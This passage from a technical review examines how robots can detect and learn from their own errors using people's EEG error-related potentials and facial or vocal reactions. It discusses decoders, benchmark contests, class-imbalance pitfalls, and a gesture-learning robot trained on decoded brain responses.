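Next, they averaged the voltage at each electrode within nine overlapping 100-millisecond windows, which together covered 100 to 600 milliseconds after the movement began. A light sensor detected the start of the movement. With 27 electrodes, this gives 243 numbers for each action.

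A classifier then combines these numbers into one score:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}(w^\top x + b), \qquad w = (\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)^{-1}(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

Here $x$ holds the 243 numbers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their averages for correct actions and errors, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the numbers vary together within each group. The constant $b$ places the boundary halfway between the two averages. The weights $w$ favour measurements that differ a lot between errors and correct actions but vary little within each group. A few hundred examples are too few to estimate $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ well, so the method uses shrinkage, which pulls the estimates toward a simpler pattern.

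Many decoders also use a spatial filter, which is a weighted sum of the electrodes. Each electrode picks up a mixture of activity from many parts of the brain, and the weighting can make the error response stand out. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, whose robot at MIT switched targets when it detected an ErrP, used a filter called xDAWN, which learns the weights from the training recordings. They then compared each new recording with the average recordings for wrong and correct reaches.

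The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the decoder reports an error. The MIT team picked the one that minimised

$$\sqrt{0.7\,(1-\text{sensitivity})^2 + 0.3\,(1-\text{specificity})^2}$$

where sensitivity is the share of errors caught and specificity is the share of correct actions passed. They gave missed errors more weight because a missed error could injure someone. The choice has a cost, though. Suppose one threshold catches 80 per cent of errors and passes 60 per cent of correct actions, and another does the reverse. The formula prefers the first, at 0.28 against 0.35. But a robot that is wrong 30 per cent of the time and switches at every alarm would end up wrong 34 per cent of the time with the first threshold and 26 per cent with the second.

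### What a new user has to provide

A decoder usually needs labelled examples from the person who will use it. At MIT, the 50 calibration reaches took about nine minutes and included only about 15 errors. The first decoder had to learn weights for 199 measurements from these examples, and the team retrained it after each later block.

Calibration can last a long time if nothing else changes. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that decoders worked as well several months later, and Ehrlich and Cheng cite stable responses over as long as 600 days. A new task is much harder, as Ehrlich and Cheng found when they trained each person's decoder on one session and tested it on the other:

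| Trained on | Tested on | Errors caught | Correct actions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Cursor | 87.3% | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| Robot | Robot | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Cursor | Robot | 34.9% | 86.4% | 60.7% |
| Robot | Cursor | 70.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The third row shows why balanced accuracy matters. That decoder missed almost two-thirds of the robot's errors, yet it classified 68.3 per cent of all actions accurately, almost the same as the decoder trained on the robot (69.0 per cent). This was possible because most of the robot's actions were correct and the decoder labelled most actions as correct.

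The gap between the first two rows is also large for two sessions that followed the same procedure. Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that the robot's turning head is harder to take in than a moving square. Accuracy also varied more between people in the robot session, where some decoders exceeded 75 per cent and one was close to chance.

### How accurate decoders are

The best results come from tasks done on a screen. In *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012), eleven people spelled words through EEG, and a second decoder cancelled letters that triggered an error response. This decoder was right 89.1 per cent of the time during live use, and people spelled 49 per cent faster with it.

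Studies with robots have usually had weaker results. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues detected errors with 64 per cent accuracy in four people whose EEG controlled the robot and 65 per cent in seven who only watched it, even with all of a session's data and no time limit. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 56 and 59 per cent, so the real labels improved it by only six to eight points. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 studies with average accuracies from 54 to 87 per cent, the lowest from a test with two people.

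Better algorithms may not close the gap. Yasemin (2022), in *Single trial detection of error-related potentials in brain-machine interfaces*, took decoding methods from studies that had reported a balanced accuracy of at least 75 per cent and ran them on 11 datasets. The scores ranged from about 58 to 73 per cent. The linear classifier with shrinkage was the most robust method, but accuracy depended heavily on the task and on how clear the recorded response was. A high score in one study may therefore reflect the task more than the decoder.

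### New people and cheaper equipment

A robot that serves many people would ideally work without calibration for each one. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, trained decoders on ten of the eleven people in Ehrlich and Cheng's cursor data and tested them on the eleventh, repeating this for each person. Their method reached a balanced accuracy of 76.6 per cent with three electrodes, compared with 72.7 per cent for an earlier method with 27 electrodes. They also used a filter that needs only past data, as a live system must, whereas many earlier studies used filters that also use later data from the recording.

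This is good progress, but it is still 13 points below Ehrlich and Cheng's personal decoders on the cursor task, though the filters and electrodes also differed. Wyman and Hirshfield did not test the harder robot recordings. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, still lists decoding across people as a fundamental challenge.

Fava, Villani and Sabattini (2025), in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, report much higher figures for new people, including a recall of 99.1 per cent. Recall is meant to be the share of errors caught, but here it probably refers to correct actions instead. One of their models has an accuracy of 89.4 per cent and an F1 score of 92.6, where F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. These figures imply that correctly detected "errors" made up about two-thirds of all trials, although the paper describes errors as the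 minority. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, their best results were 78.0 per cent accuracy, 98.8 per cent recall and an F1 of 87.7. If a fifth of actions are errors, a decoder that labels every action as correct would get 80, 100 and 89 on the same measures.

There is little evidence that consumer headsets can read error responses. Wyman and Hirshfield got their three-electrode result by removing the other channels from laboratory recordings, so it does not show how well a cheap three-electrode headset would work. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, transferred decoders between simple games and tested five people with a low-cost OpenBCI board, but they attached the board to a research cap. Meyer, Mangalore and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Pilot Study on ErrPs for Different Usage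 Conditions*, tested a mobile device with a short setup time on people using a powered exoskeleton. Dry electrodes would save preparation time because they need no gel, but *Recent Advances in Portable Dry Electrode EEG* reports that they pick up more noise from the surroundings.

### Error or surprise?

In most of these experiments the robot is usually right, so its errors are also rare events. A decoder could score well by detecting either error or rarity, and neuroscientists disagree about which of the two the brain response reflects.

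Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The neural basis of human error processing*, proposed that the dip in the EEG after an error is a learning signal. When an outcome is worse than expected, activity in the brain's dopamine system briefly drops, which produces the dip. On this account, a better-than-expected outcome should not produce the same response. Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, argued that this brain region predicts the outcomes of actions and responds when a prediction fails, whether the result is good or bad.

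One way to test whether the response reflects error or surprise is to make errors common. If a robot is wrong half the time and the response reflects only surprise, the average response should be the same for errors and correct actions. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe experiments with error rates of 50 and 40 per cent in which the averages still differed, but by less. They conclude that rarity affects the response but cannot fully explain it.

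The smaller size doesn't favour either account, because both predict a weaker response when errors are more common. If a correct action is worth 1 and an error 0, then as the error rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent, an error goes from being 0.8 worse than expected to 0.5 worse, and its surprise falls from 2.3 bits to 1. The difference that remains at 50 per cent is better evidence for error, but people who have just given a device a command may expect it to obey, however often it has failed, so an error may still surprise them.

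The MIT recordings of people who only watched avoid that problem, because those people gave no commands. In most of those sessions errors were as common as correct reaches, and decoders still did better than chance, though only by about six points. Ehrlich and Cheng's blocks with 50 per cent errors are less useful here, because they were analysed together with the 20 per cent blocks. The robot could also move in two wrong directions, so each wrong direction came up only a quarter of the time even in the 50 per cent blocks.

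A stronger test is to make success the rare outcome. Jessup, Busemeyer and Brown (2010) did this in a gambling task, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. When losses were more common than wins, the medial frontal region responded more strongly to the unexpected wins. Alexander and Brown's account predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with a signal for bad outcomes only. But fMRI is too slow to separate a response at 250 milliseconds from one at 600, so we can't tell from this result whether the EEG dip itself reverses.

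*Surprise and error* (Wessel et al., 2012) compared people's own mistakes with unexpected novel events, matching how often the two occurred. In the EEG, a single source contributed to both responses, and a second experiment with fMRI found overlapping activity in the medial frontal cortex. These results support the idea that the two responses share circuitry, but a decoder might still tell them apart because it uses the whole waveform across several electrodes, and the responses may differ in other parts of that signal.

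Using the whole waveform can also make the problem worse. *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* describes the P300, a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after rare, unexpected or informative events, usually strongest toward the back of the head. It overlaps in time with the last peak of the ErrP. Poole and Lee note that the P300 grows as an event becomes rarer, so a decoder calibrated on rare errors is likely to rely on it.

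Wyman and Hirshfield's results suggest that ErrP decoders use more than this. They measured how often a decoder rated a randomly chosen event of the kind it was meant to detect above a randomly chosen other event. The five methods scored 0.83 to 0.86 on errors in the cursor task but only 0.66 to 0.72 on the P300 in a different task. This is weak evidence because the two tasks looked very different.

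The response also varies with the size of the error. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, 16 people steered a cursor that occasionally veered off by different angles, and the decoder's output varied with the size of the angle. This could help a learner tell a small mistake from a serious one. It doesn't show whether the response reflects error or surprise, because a larger deviation is both a worse error and a bigger surprise.

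Overall, the recordings support the view that the responses reflect both error and surprise. People's brains respond differently to errors and correct actions even when both are equally common, and expectation changes the size of the response. It is much less certain how the response behaves when most actions are errors. This matters most at the start of training, when an agent may be wrong most of the time. A response to bad outcomes would still correctly penalize the agent's errors then, whereas a response to any surprise would penalize its first successes.

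Even while neuroscientists disagree, a designer can reduce this risk by calibrating the decoder with equal numbers of errors and correct actions, which makes it less likely to rely on rarity. Adding a block in which the robot is usually wrong would then show whether the decoder raises alarms after errors or after the rare correct actions.

### What else a decoder can pick up

A decoder can accurately distinguish errors from correct actions using signals that don't come from error processing. For example, if people's eyes move in different directions after wrong and right movements, the decoder can use the electrical signal from the eye movements to tell them apart. Researchers can prevent this by balancing the positions of the targets, and Chavarriaga and colleagues report that eye movements have generally had little influence on decoders.

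What people see can also differ between correct and wrong movements. In Ehrlich and Cheng's task, a frame appeared around the square about 330 milliseconds after the movement began, green for correct and red for wrong. The decoder used data up to 600 milliseconds, so its later windows could contain a response to the colour. Colour probably explains little of the result, because the largest difference came at about 260 milliseconds, before the frame appeared, and the robot session used the same frame but gave far lower accuracy. Still, a decoder for a robot in a home would not have a coloured frame to help it.

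The same concern applies to the second error response at MIT, which followed when the robot misread the person's EEG. Accuracy was 86.5 per cent when the robot started toward the correct target and then wrongly switched. In those cases the arm changed course and the robot's display changed to an embarrassed face, but neither happened when it correctly carried on. Across all second errors, including those where the robot wrongly failed to switch, accuracy was 74 per cent, still well above the 58 per cent expected by chance.

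*Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 to 91 per cent accuracy in detecting error responses with its best method, in 12 people who watched an agent move through a maze. Participants pressed a button whenever they noticed an error, and the researchers aligned the error recordings to the button press but the other recordings to the moment the agent reached a junction. The decoder could therefore succeed by recognising the brain activity that accompanies a finger movement. Accuracy generally fell when tones or vibrations contradicted what the person saw, and this lower accuracy may be a better guide to noisy settings than the headline figure.

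Laboratory experiments also have the advantage of exact timing, because a light sensor or a switch marks when each event happens. When a robot moves continuously, there is no such marker, so the decoder has to check the recording repeatedly. If it checks once a second and correctly classifies 90 per cent of uneventful moments, it will still raise about six false alarms a minute.

Participants also know that watching for errors is their job. All 13 studies in Achanccaray and colleagues' review took place in laboratories, and in most of them the researchers programmed the mistakes, usually in 20 to 35 per cent of trials. Two of the studies tested the effect of reduced attention. In one, mental arithmetic weakened the response to a robot arm that stopped unexpectedly. In the other, boredom weakened the response in the second half of a long maze task.

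Chavarriaga and colleagues describe one study in which the errors were real. Nine people typed numbers that a computer read aloud, and they mistyped between 0.4 and 3.6 per cent of them. The decoder detected 69 per cent of these errors but recognised only 52 per cent of correct keystrokes as correct, for a balanced accuracy of about 60 per cent. This may be partly because careful typists make few mistakes, which leaves few examples of errors to train a decoder on.

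## Recordings of faces and voices when robots fail

A camera and a microphone can record a reaction from a few metres away, without the cap and calibration session that EEG needs. But people's faces and voices also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. Most studies have therefore started by testing whether software can tell from a recording that the robot has just failed, which is a narrower question than whether a robot can learn from these reactions.

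### Turning a reaction into numbers

Most detectors use measurements taken from the video rather than the video itself. For each frame, software such as OpenFace estimates the position and angle of the head and the presence and strength of facial action units, which are small muscle movements such as raising the inner eyebrows, lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the mouth. Some studies add the direction of gaze. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, extracted 43 such numbers per frame, at 30 frames a second.

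They also measured the sound of speech 100 times a second, using 25 features such as loudness, pitch and unsteadiness. Other software identified who was speaking and transcribed the words, which a language model turned into 512 numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings. In *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024) also tracked the body, using the distances between points on the torso, arms and head and how fast those distances changed.

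The alternative is to train a neural network on raw video. The network can use cues that the action units leave out, but it can also pick up on the lighting or the furniture behind the person. People can also be identified from raw video, so both teams released only the extracted numbers.

All these measurements are noisy. *REPAIR-Bench* (Pioldi, Batra and colleagues, 2026) found that the noise in facial measurements was often as large as the changes that followed a robot's failure. The paper adds that even human observers often struggle to see a clear difference.

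### How a sliding-window detector works

A single frame can't show whether a raised eyebrow is a reaction or just how the person looks. The detector therefore examines a short stretch of the recording, called a window, and moves it forward in small steps. At each step it computes

$$p_t = f(x_{t-W}, \dots, x_t)$$

and raises an alarm if $p_t$ is above a threshold. Here $x_t$ holds the measurements at time $t$, $W$ is the length of the window, $f$ is the trained model and $p_t$ is its estimate of the probability that the window contains an error. Pioldi and colleagues describe each window by the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of 21 measurements, so their model receives 84 numbers per window.

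Training requires a label for each window. Cao and colleagues used three-second windows starting half a second apart, and labeled a window as an error if any part of it overlapped with one. If an error lasts from second 10 to second 12, nine windows overlap it. The earliest runs from 7.5 to 10.5 seconds, so it contains only half a second of the error and perhaps no reaction to it. Longer windows are more likely to capture the whole reaction, but they can delay the alarm.

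### Testing on people the model has never seen

Cao and colleagues' recordings contain about 1.7 million video frames, but only 42 people. Neighbouring windows share most of their frames, so if researchers split the windows at random between training and testing, almost every test window has a near-copy in the training data. The model can then score well by matching the person, posture and lighting to a training window labelled as a reaction to an error.

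Keeping all of a person's recordings on one side of the split removes that shortcut. It also tests whether a system can interpret the reactions of someone new, as a robot in a shop or hospital would have to. But it leaves few people for testing. The 2024 and 2025 datasets each had five people in the test set, so one person with an unusually blank or lively face could shift the result noticeably.

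### The ERR@HRI challenges

ERR@HRI (HRI stands for human–robot interaction) is a series of contests in which teams build detectors from the same recordings. The organisers score the detectors on people whose labels the teams haven't seen, and publish a baseline, a fairly standard model for the teams to beat.

The 2024 recordings came from a workplace where a robot coach led employees through well-being exercises over four weeks. Of the 43 employees, 23 agreed to share their data, which came to 89 sessions and about 700 minutes. Two annotators marked the robot's mistakes, such as interrupting or not responding, and the moments when the person seemed awkward. The contest had three tasks: finding the mistakes, the awkward moments, and "ruptures", which meant either of the two. The baselines reached balanced accuracies of 54, 57 and 50 per cent, which Spitale and colleagues call slightly above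 chance.

In the 2025 recordings, people talked with a social robot or a voice assistant, both running on large language models. They planned a trip, diagnosed an illness, chose items to survive in a desert or debated a political question. The coders counted errors in two ways. They found 414 cases where the robot visibly departed from its design and 224 where a user broke in to correct it. The two sets only partly overlap, since users let many errors pass and sometimes objected when the robot was working as designed.

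Users also objected more often with one robot than with the other. In debates with the social robot, the coders found 85 errors by the system's standard and 82 by the users' behaviour. In debates with the voice assistant, they found 88 by the system's standard but only 27 by the users' behaviour. The topics and participants also differed, so the robot's appearance may not explain the difference. But an agent that treats silence as approval would have learned much more about its faults from the first group than from the second.

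Cao and colleagues also ran their baseline as if the recordings were live. It caught 40 per cent of the errors defined by the system's standard, with 163 false alarms, and 29 per cent of those defined by the users' behaviour, with 97 false alarms. These figures are consistent with catching 34 of 86 errors in the first case and 9 of 31 in the second. About one alarm in six was real in the first case and one in twelve in the second, even though the scoring was lenient and accepted any alarm that overlapped an error or came within a second of one. Two teams did better than the baseline on each task.

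*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, which switched to raw webcam video and two datasets collected online. The first comes from *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023). Its 45 participants watched 46 short videos, 40 showing a robot or a person failing and six showing no failure. The detector has to identify which kind of video is playing from footage of the viewer alone. The baseline had a balanced accuracy of 50.4 per cent.

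The second dataset comes from *Bad Idea, Right?* (Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues, 2024), which observes that people often show when they expect something to go wrong. In the study, 29 people watched 30 videos that stopped before the outcome, and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The detector had to infer each prediction from about two seconds of video of the person's face. The baseline's AUC was 0.564, meaning it ranked a random clip of someone who predicted "badly" above a random clip of someone who predicted "well" about 56 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.

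A robot that could read such expectations might stop before it did any damage. Training a robot on them is riskier, because the labels record what the viewer expected, and the viewer may have been wrong. The robot would learn to avoid anything that looks dangerous, including moves it can make safely.

Nine teams signed up in 2026 and three submitted valid models, each of which beat the baseline in at least one track. Parreira and colleagues don't give the winning scores, so it is unclear how far above chance the best model scored.

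### How class imbalance flatters a detector

In the BAD test set, 87 per cent of the clips show a failure. A program that always answers "failure" is therefore right 87 per cent of the time, and its F1 score for failures is 0.93. Macro F1 is a better measure because it averages the F1 scores for the two classes. The same program scores only 0.46 on it, since it never recognises a clip without a failure.

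The 2026 baseline was hardly better. Its F1 was 0.892 for failures and 0.113 for the other clips, with a macro F1 of 0.502. These scores fit a model that labelled 259 of the 283 failure clips and 39 of the 43 others as failures, about 91 per cent of each. In failure clips, its first "failure" label also came suspiciously early, after about 9 per cent of the clip on average. That is 1.4 seconds into a clip of typical length, probably before most of the failures had happened.

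The same comparison is possible for the 2024 contest. *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data* (Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, 2024) describes Ghent University's entry, which included a model that almost always answered "no error". The last two columns of the table show what a program would score by always giving the more common answer.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy of the constant answer | Macro F1 of the constant answer |
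|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 baseline, robot mistakes | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Janssens and colleagues, robot mistakes | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 2024 baseline, awkwardness | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 2024 baseline, ruptures | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The Ghent model in the second row is 11 percentage points more accurate than the baseline in the first, although it had learned almost nothing about mistakes. Cao and colleagues' baseline has an even higher accuracy, 97 per cent, for errors identified from users' behaviour, but only about 3 per cent of the windows contained such an error, so a model that never detected one would score about the same.

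Designers can penalize missed errors more heavily in training, but this doesn't give the model any more information for detecting them. When Janssens and colleagues did this, the F1 score for robot mistakes rose from 0.09 to 0.30 on their validation data, and accuracy fell from 85 to 45 per cent. Mistakes took up about 16 per cent of the recording time, so a program that always answered "mistake" would have had an F1 score of about 0.28.

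### Detectors on working robots

Studies by single teams report much better results. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) recorded people's faces while a robot made mistakes in a physical task, and used the recordings to train a real-time error detector. They also tested it on other tasks and kinds of error, and found that facial responses could still show when an error had happened. This matters because the people were working with the robot on a task and had no social reason to make faces at it.

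The same three researchers tested a complete system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025). The system combined facial action units and speech with the user's feedback and the context of the error. In a study with 28 people, they compared it with the usual arrangement, in which the robot waits for the user to report a problem. The new system detected errors reliably and sooner, and users preferred it.

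This is the best evidence that reactions can help a robot during a task, because the detector had to work live and users had to put up with its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about faces, since the system also used speech, context and deliberate feedback. Waiting for a report is also slow, so a detector can easily be faster. Alarms can be less accurate when they are used to help during a task than when they are used for training, because a user can dismiss a false alarm immediately, whereas a robot learning from it may penalize a correct action.

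### A camera worn around the neck

In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing the person helps. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointed up at the chin and cheeks. After a five-minute session in which each participant copied expressions from a video, a neural network used the camera images to reconstruct the whole face as 52 movements and three head angles. Each participant then watched 30 clips: ten of robots failing, ten of people failing and ten without failures. The results come from 25 people.

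| Training data | Neckband | OpenFace with an ordinary camera |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| 5% of the same person's data | 84.7% | 78.8% |

Networks that worked directly on images from either camera were right only 52 to 53 per cent of the time with new people. Since 58 per cent of the frames were labelled "neutral", that is worse than always answering "neutral".

The gap of about 19 points between the two rows suggests that a short calibration session could make a face much easier to read, but it may overstate the benefit because the team picked the 5 per cent at random from the same recordings it used for testing. The sample contained about 180 frames per person, or an average of six from each clip. The model could have learned how a person sat or held their head during a particular clip, and recognised the clip rather than the reaction. Training on some clips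 and testing on others would show how much of the gap comes from recognising reactions.

Even the results for new people may be slightly too high, because everyone watched the same 30 clips. If one clip makes viewers turn their heads to follow a lawnmower, the model can learn to associate that movement with failure, and the association will also hold for new viewers of that clip. The BAD dataset has the same weakness, with only six videos that show no failure.

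### The hospital cart

In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) recorded people using a robotic crash cart, a wheeled cabinet that holds emergency drugs and equipment in a hospital. The cart told people by voice and coloured lights which drawer to open. An operator next to the cart appeared only to supervise it, but secretly controlled it and made it fail in four ways: it said "open the drawer" without saying which, paused for three seconds, pointed to the wrong drawer, or said that it hadn't understood. The 41 participants, 12 of them healthcare workers, normally went through each failure once and had one trial without a failure. The dataset has 214 samples.

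Pioldi and colleagues used these recordings to test detectors on new people. The detectors had to predict whether the failure had already happened in each time window, using only the person's face and head. A model that used a person's earlier trials had an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for one that treated each trial separately. The higher score is far above the ERR@HRI baselines.

Some of the difference may come from the design of the trials. Most trials contained a failure, and every window after it was labeled "after", so the time elapsed since the start of the trial is a clue to the label. The better model also received a marker for whether each earlier trial had failed. Most people had exactly one success, so after that success, an accurate marker would show that all their remaining trials were failures. Half of the timing estimates were also off by about three seconds or more, which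 is enough to attribute the failure to the wrong action if a robot acts every second.

### Why single studies and shared benchmarks disagree

The ERR@HRI contests test detectors on people they were not trained on, and the neck-camera results suggest that this alone could account for a large part of the gap. The contests also use recordings that were not made for a particular detector, whereas a team that designs the task, the errors and the detector together can choose errors that people are likely to react to.

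Some of the weakness lies in the benchmarks. The BAD label applies to a whole clip, including the seconds before anything goes wrong, even if the viewer never reacts. The organisers then take a majority vote over the windows in a clip. With the baseline's settings, a clip of typical length has about 37 windows, and a two-second wince shows up in seven or eight of them. A detector that flagged every window containing the wince and no others would therefore get the clip wrong. Batra and colleagues describe an earlier dataset by Stiber's team that avoids this problem by marking when each error starts and when the person's reaction begins and ends.

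The people in the BAD dataset also had little reason to care about the mistakes they saw, because they were watching clips of somebody else's robot. A robot's mistake directly affects someone who needs a drug from the right drawer. People may react more strongly to their own robot, but those reactions may also be harder to read because people move around and talk while reacting.

The benchmarks are the better guide to what a robot can learn from a stranger's face alone, which is currently very little. They are less informative about a robot that knows what it was trying to do and when it acted, and has some recordings of its user. The difference in accuracy matters a lot for training. A yes/no signal that is right 54 per cent of the time, like the 2024 baseline for robot mistakes, carries at most about 0.005 bits. One that is right two-thirds of the time, like the neckband with new people,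 carries up to 0.08 bits, as much as about 18 of the weaker signals.

### One expression, several meanings

Psychological research also gives reason to doubt that a face can show what someone thinks of a robot. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence that people's facial movements reveal their emotions. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. How people express an emotion varies between cultures and situations, and between people in the same situation.

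Engineers can reply that a decoder doesn't need to know what anyone feels. It needs only a statistical link between the expression and the error:

$$\frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{frown})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{frown})} = \frac{P(\text{frown} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{frown} \mid \text{correct})} \times \frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{correct})}$$

If someone frowns after 30 per cent of a robot's errors and 10 per cent of its correct actions, seeing a frown triples the odds that the robot has made an error, whether the frown expresses anger, confusion or thought. A smile would also be evidence of an error if the person smiled more often after errors than after correct actions.

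The reply is right, but the decoder works only if the link between frowns and errors stays the same for new people and new tasks. Suppose the next user frowns whenever they concentrate, after 30 per cent of errors and 30 per cent of correct actions. Their frown is no evidence of an error, yet the decoder still triples the odds of one. The variation that Barrett and colleagues describe would therefore produce poor results with new people. The benchmarks do find such results, but noisy measurements and poor labels would have the same effect.

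The hospital cart trials are an example of how the situation can change what a reaction means. After the session, participants named their main emotion in each trial. In the 189 trials that Batra and colleagues analysed, people mostly reported confusion, annoyance or frustration after failures. Surprise was the most common answer after successes (11 of 36) but rare after failures (8 of 153). A decoder that recognised surprise perfectly and treated it as a sign of error would have been wrong in 11 of the 19 trials where people reported surprise. These self-reports don't show what participants' faces did, but they fit the theoretical argument that success becomes the surprising outcome when a robot usually fails.

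Calibrating the decoder for each user would deal with differences between people, but reactions also change as the same person gets used to a robot. As the cart failed repeatedly, confusion became less common and frustration became more common. A decoder trained on someone's reactions to the first few failures would be trained to detect confusion when the person was more likely to be frustrated.

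## Experiments that trained agents on brain responses and facial reactions

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent can learn from a decoder. Agents have often learned from inaccurate decoders, and an agent with a long and varied task may learn little from an accurate one. Several teams have tested this by training agents, but only some had a person watch the agent as it learned.

Two of the researchers have the surname Kim. Su Kyoung Kim works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Bremen, and Suzie Kim works at Korea University in Seoul.

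### Teaching a robot what gestures mean

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, 2017) asked people to control a robot arm with hand gestures whose meaning the robot had to learn. Seven people used a simulated arm and seven used a real one, including two who used both. A camera reduced each gesture to four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how tightly the hand closed. The robot then moved left, right or forward. If the person had meant a different movement, the researchers expected the person's brain to produce an error-related potential (ErrP).

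With the real arm, people chose their gestures freely and no screen displayed the right answer. Only the person knew which movement was correct, so the researchers had to film the sessions to work out how often the robot had gone wrong.

To calibrate the decoder, each person first watched 360 preprogrammed movements, 40 of them wrong. This took 24 minutes with the simulated arm and 48 with the real one. In the live sessions, the decoder examined two overlapping stretches of EEG after each movement began. The robot received a reward of 1 if neither stretch contained an ErrP, and 0 otherwise.

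Checking twice catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If each check caught 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct movements, two independent checks would catch 96 per cent and wrongly flag 19 per cent. Both increases would be smaller in practice because the two stretches shared most of their data.

The robot learned with a method called LinUCB, which other researchers had developed for recommending news articles. For each movement $a$, it keeps a matrix $A_a$ and a vector $b_a$, and scores the movement for a gesture $x$ as

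$$\text{score}(a) = \hat{\theta}_a^\top x + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}, \qquad \hat{\theta}_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

The first term estimates the reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large if the robot has rarely tried that movement with similar gestures. The robot makes the movement with the highest score, receives a reward $r$, and updates

$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + x x^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r x$$

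Each $A_a$ starts as the identity matrix and each $b_a$ as zero. The Bremen team set α to 2.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only one gesture and $x$ is 1. All three movements start with a score of 2. If the first one the robot tries is correct, its score drops to 1.91, so the robot tries the other two next. Both are wrong, their scores drop to 1.41, and the robot goes back to the correct movement. The uncertainty bonus for that movement keeps shrinking, and after 18 rewards its score falls below theirs, so the robot tries a wrong movement again. These occasional checks cause a few errors, but they allow the robot to detect when the person changes what the gesture means.

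Decoding mistakes slow this process but don't necessarily lead the robot to the wrong movement. Over many repetitions, the average reward for a correct movement equals the share of correct movements that the decoder labels correct, and the average reward for a wrong movement equals the share of errors that it misses. With the real arm, these shares were 0.93 and 0.13. If the decoder's mistakes don't depend on the particular movement, the correct movement has the higher average reward whenever balanced accuracy is above 50 per cent. But at 60 per cent, the gap between the two averages shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, and the robot would need at least 16 times as many repetitions to identify the correct movement as reliably.

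Balanced accuracy averaged 91 per cent with the simulated arm and 90 per cent with the real one, far above the 68 per cent that Ehrlich and Cheng achieved with a real robot. One likely reason is that these participants were giving the robot commands, which tends to strengthen the error response. The figure for the real arm is quite uncertain because the robot made only 34 errors across all seven people, of which the decoders detected 28. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 73 to 98 per cent.

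The robots chose correctly 89 per cent of the time in simulation and 92 per cent in reality, but it is unclear how much of this they learned from EEG. Before each live session, Kim and colleagues pre-trained the robot with three examples of each gesture and perfect simulated feedback. In the simplified case above, three tries are exactly enough to find the correct movement, so the robot may have learned most of the correct movements before the first brain response arrived. Kim and colleagues did not compare it with a robot that had only the pre-training. Errors became rarer in the second half of the simulated sessions for all seven people, but the shrinking bonus for uncertainty would also reduce errors over time.

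### Starting from nothing

A follow-up, *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals* (Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner, 2020), provides better evidence. It tested eight people with a robot that could also move upward. Each person began with three gestures, and after about 30 trials a tone signalled that they could add a fourth whenever they liked. The robot was pre-trained on a few examples in some sessions and started untrained in others. It now lost 0.25 points for each ErrP.

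Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) analysed these sessions in detail in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*. The robot made the wrong movement 32 per cent of the time without pre-training and 13 per cent of the time with it. A robot that picked among four movements at random would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. The robot without pre-training learned with seven of the eight people, and its only feedback was the decoded EEG, so this is good evidence that live brain responses can teach a robot a simple task.

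The new gesture caused few extra errors. Without pre-training, errors fell sharply after the first third of the session, even though people had just added the gesture, because the robot was still learning the original three. With pre-training, errors rose slightly after the addition, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

The comparison between sessions with and without pre-training is less reliable. Everyone did the pre-trained sessions first because the researchers worried that a robot that made many errors would frustrate people, so tiredness may have made the later sessions worse. One person was too tired to do more than one session without pre-training.

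These results also bear on whether the decoded response follows error or surprise. A decoder that mainly detected surprise would have punished the robot's rare early successes. The robot usually learned, which suggests that the decoder detected something closer to error. The evidence is indirect, because people may still have expected the robot to obey early on, and the early phase of each session was short.

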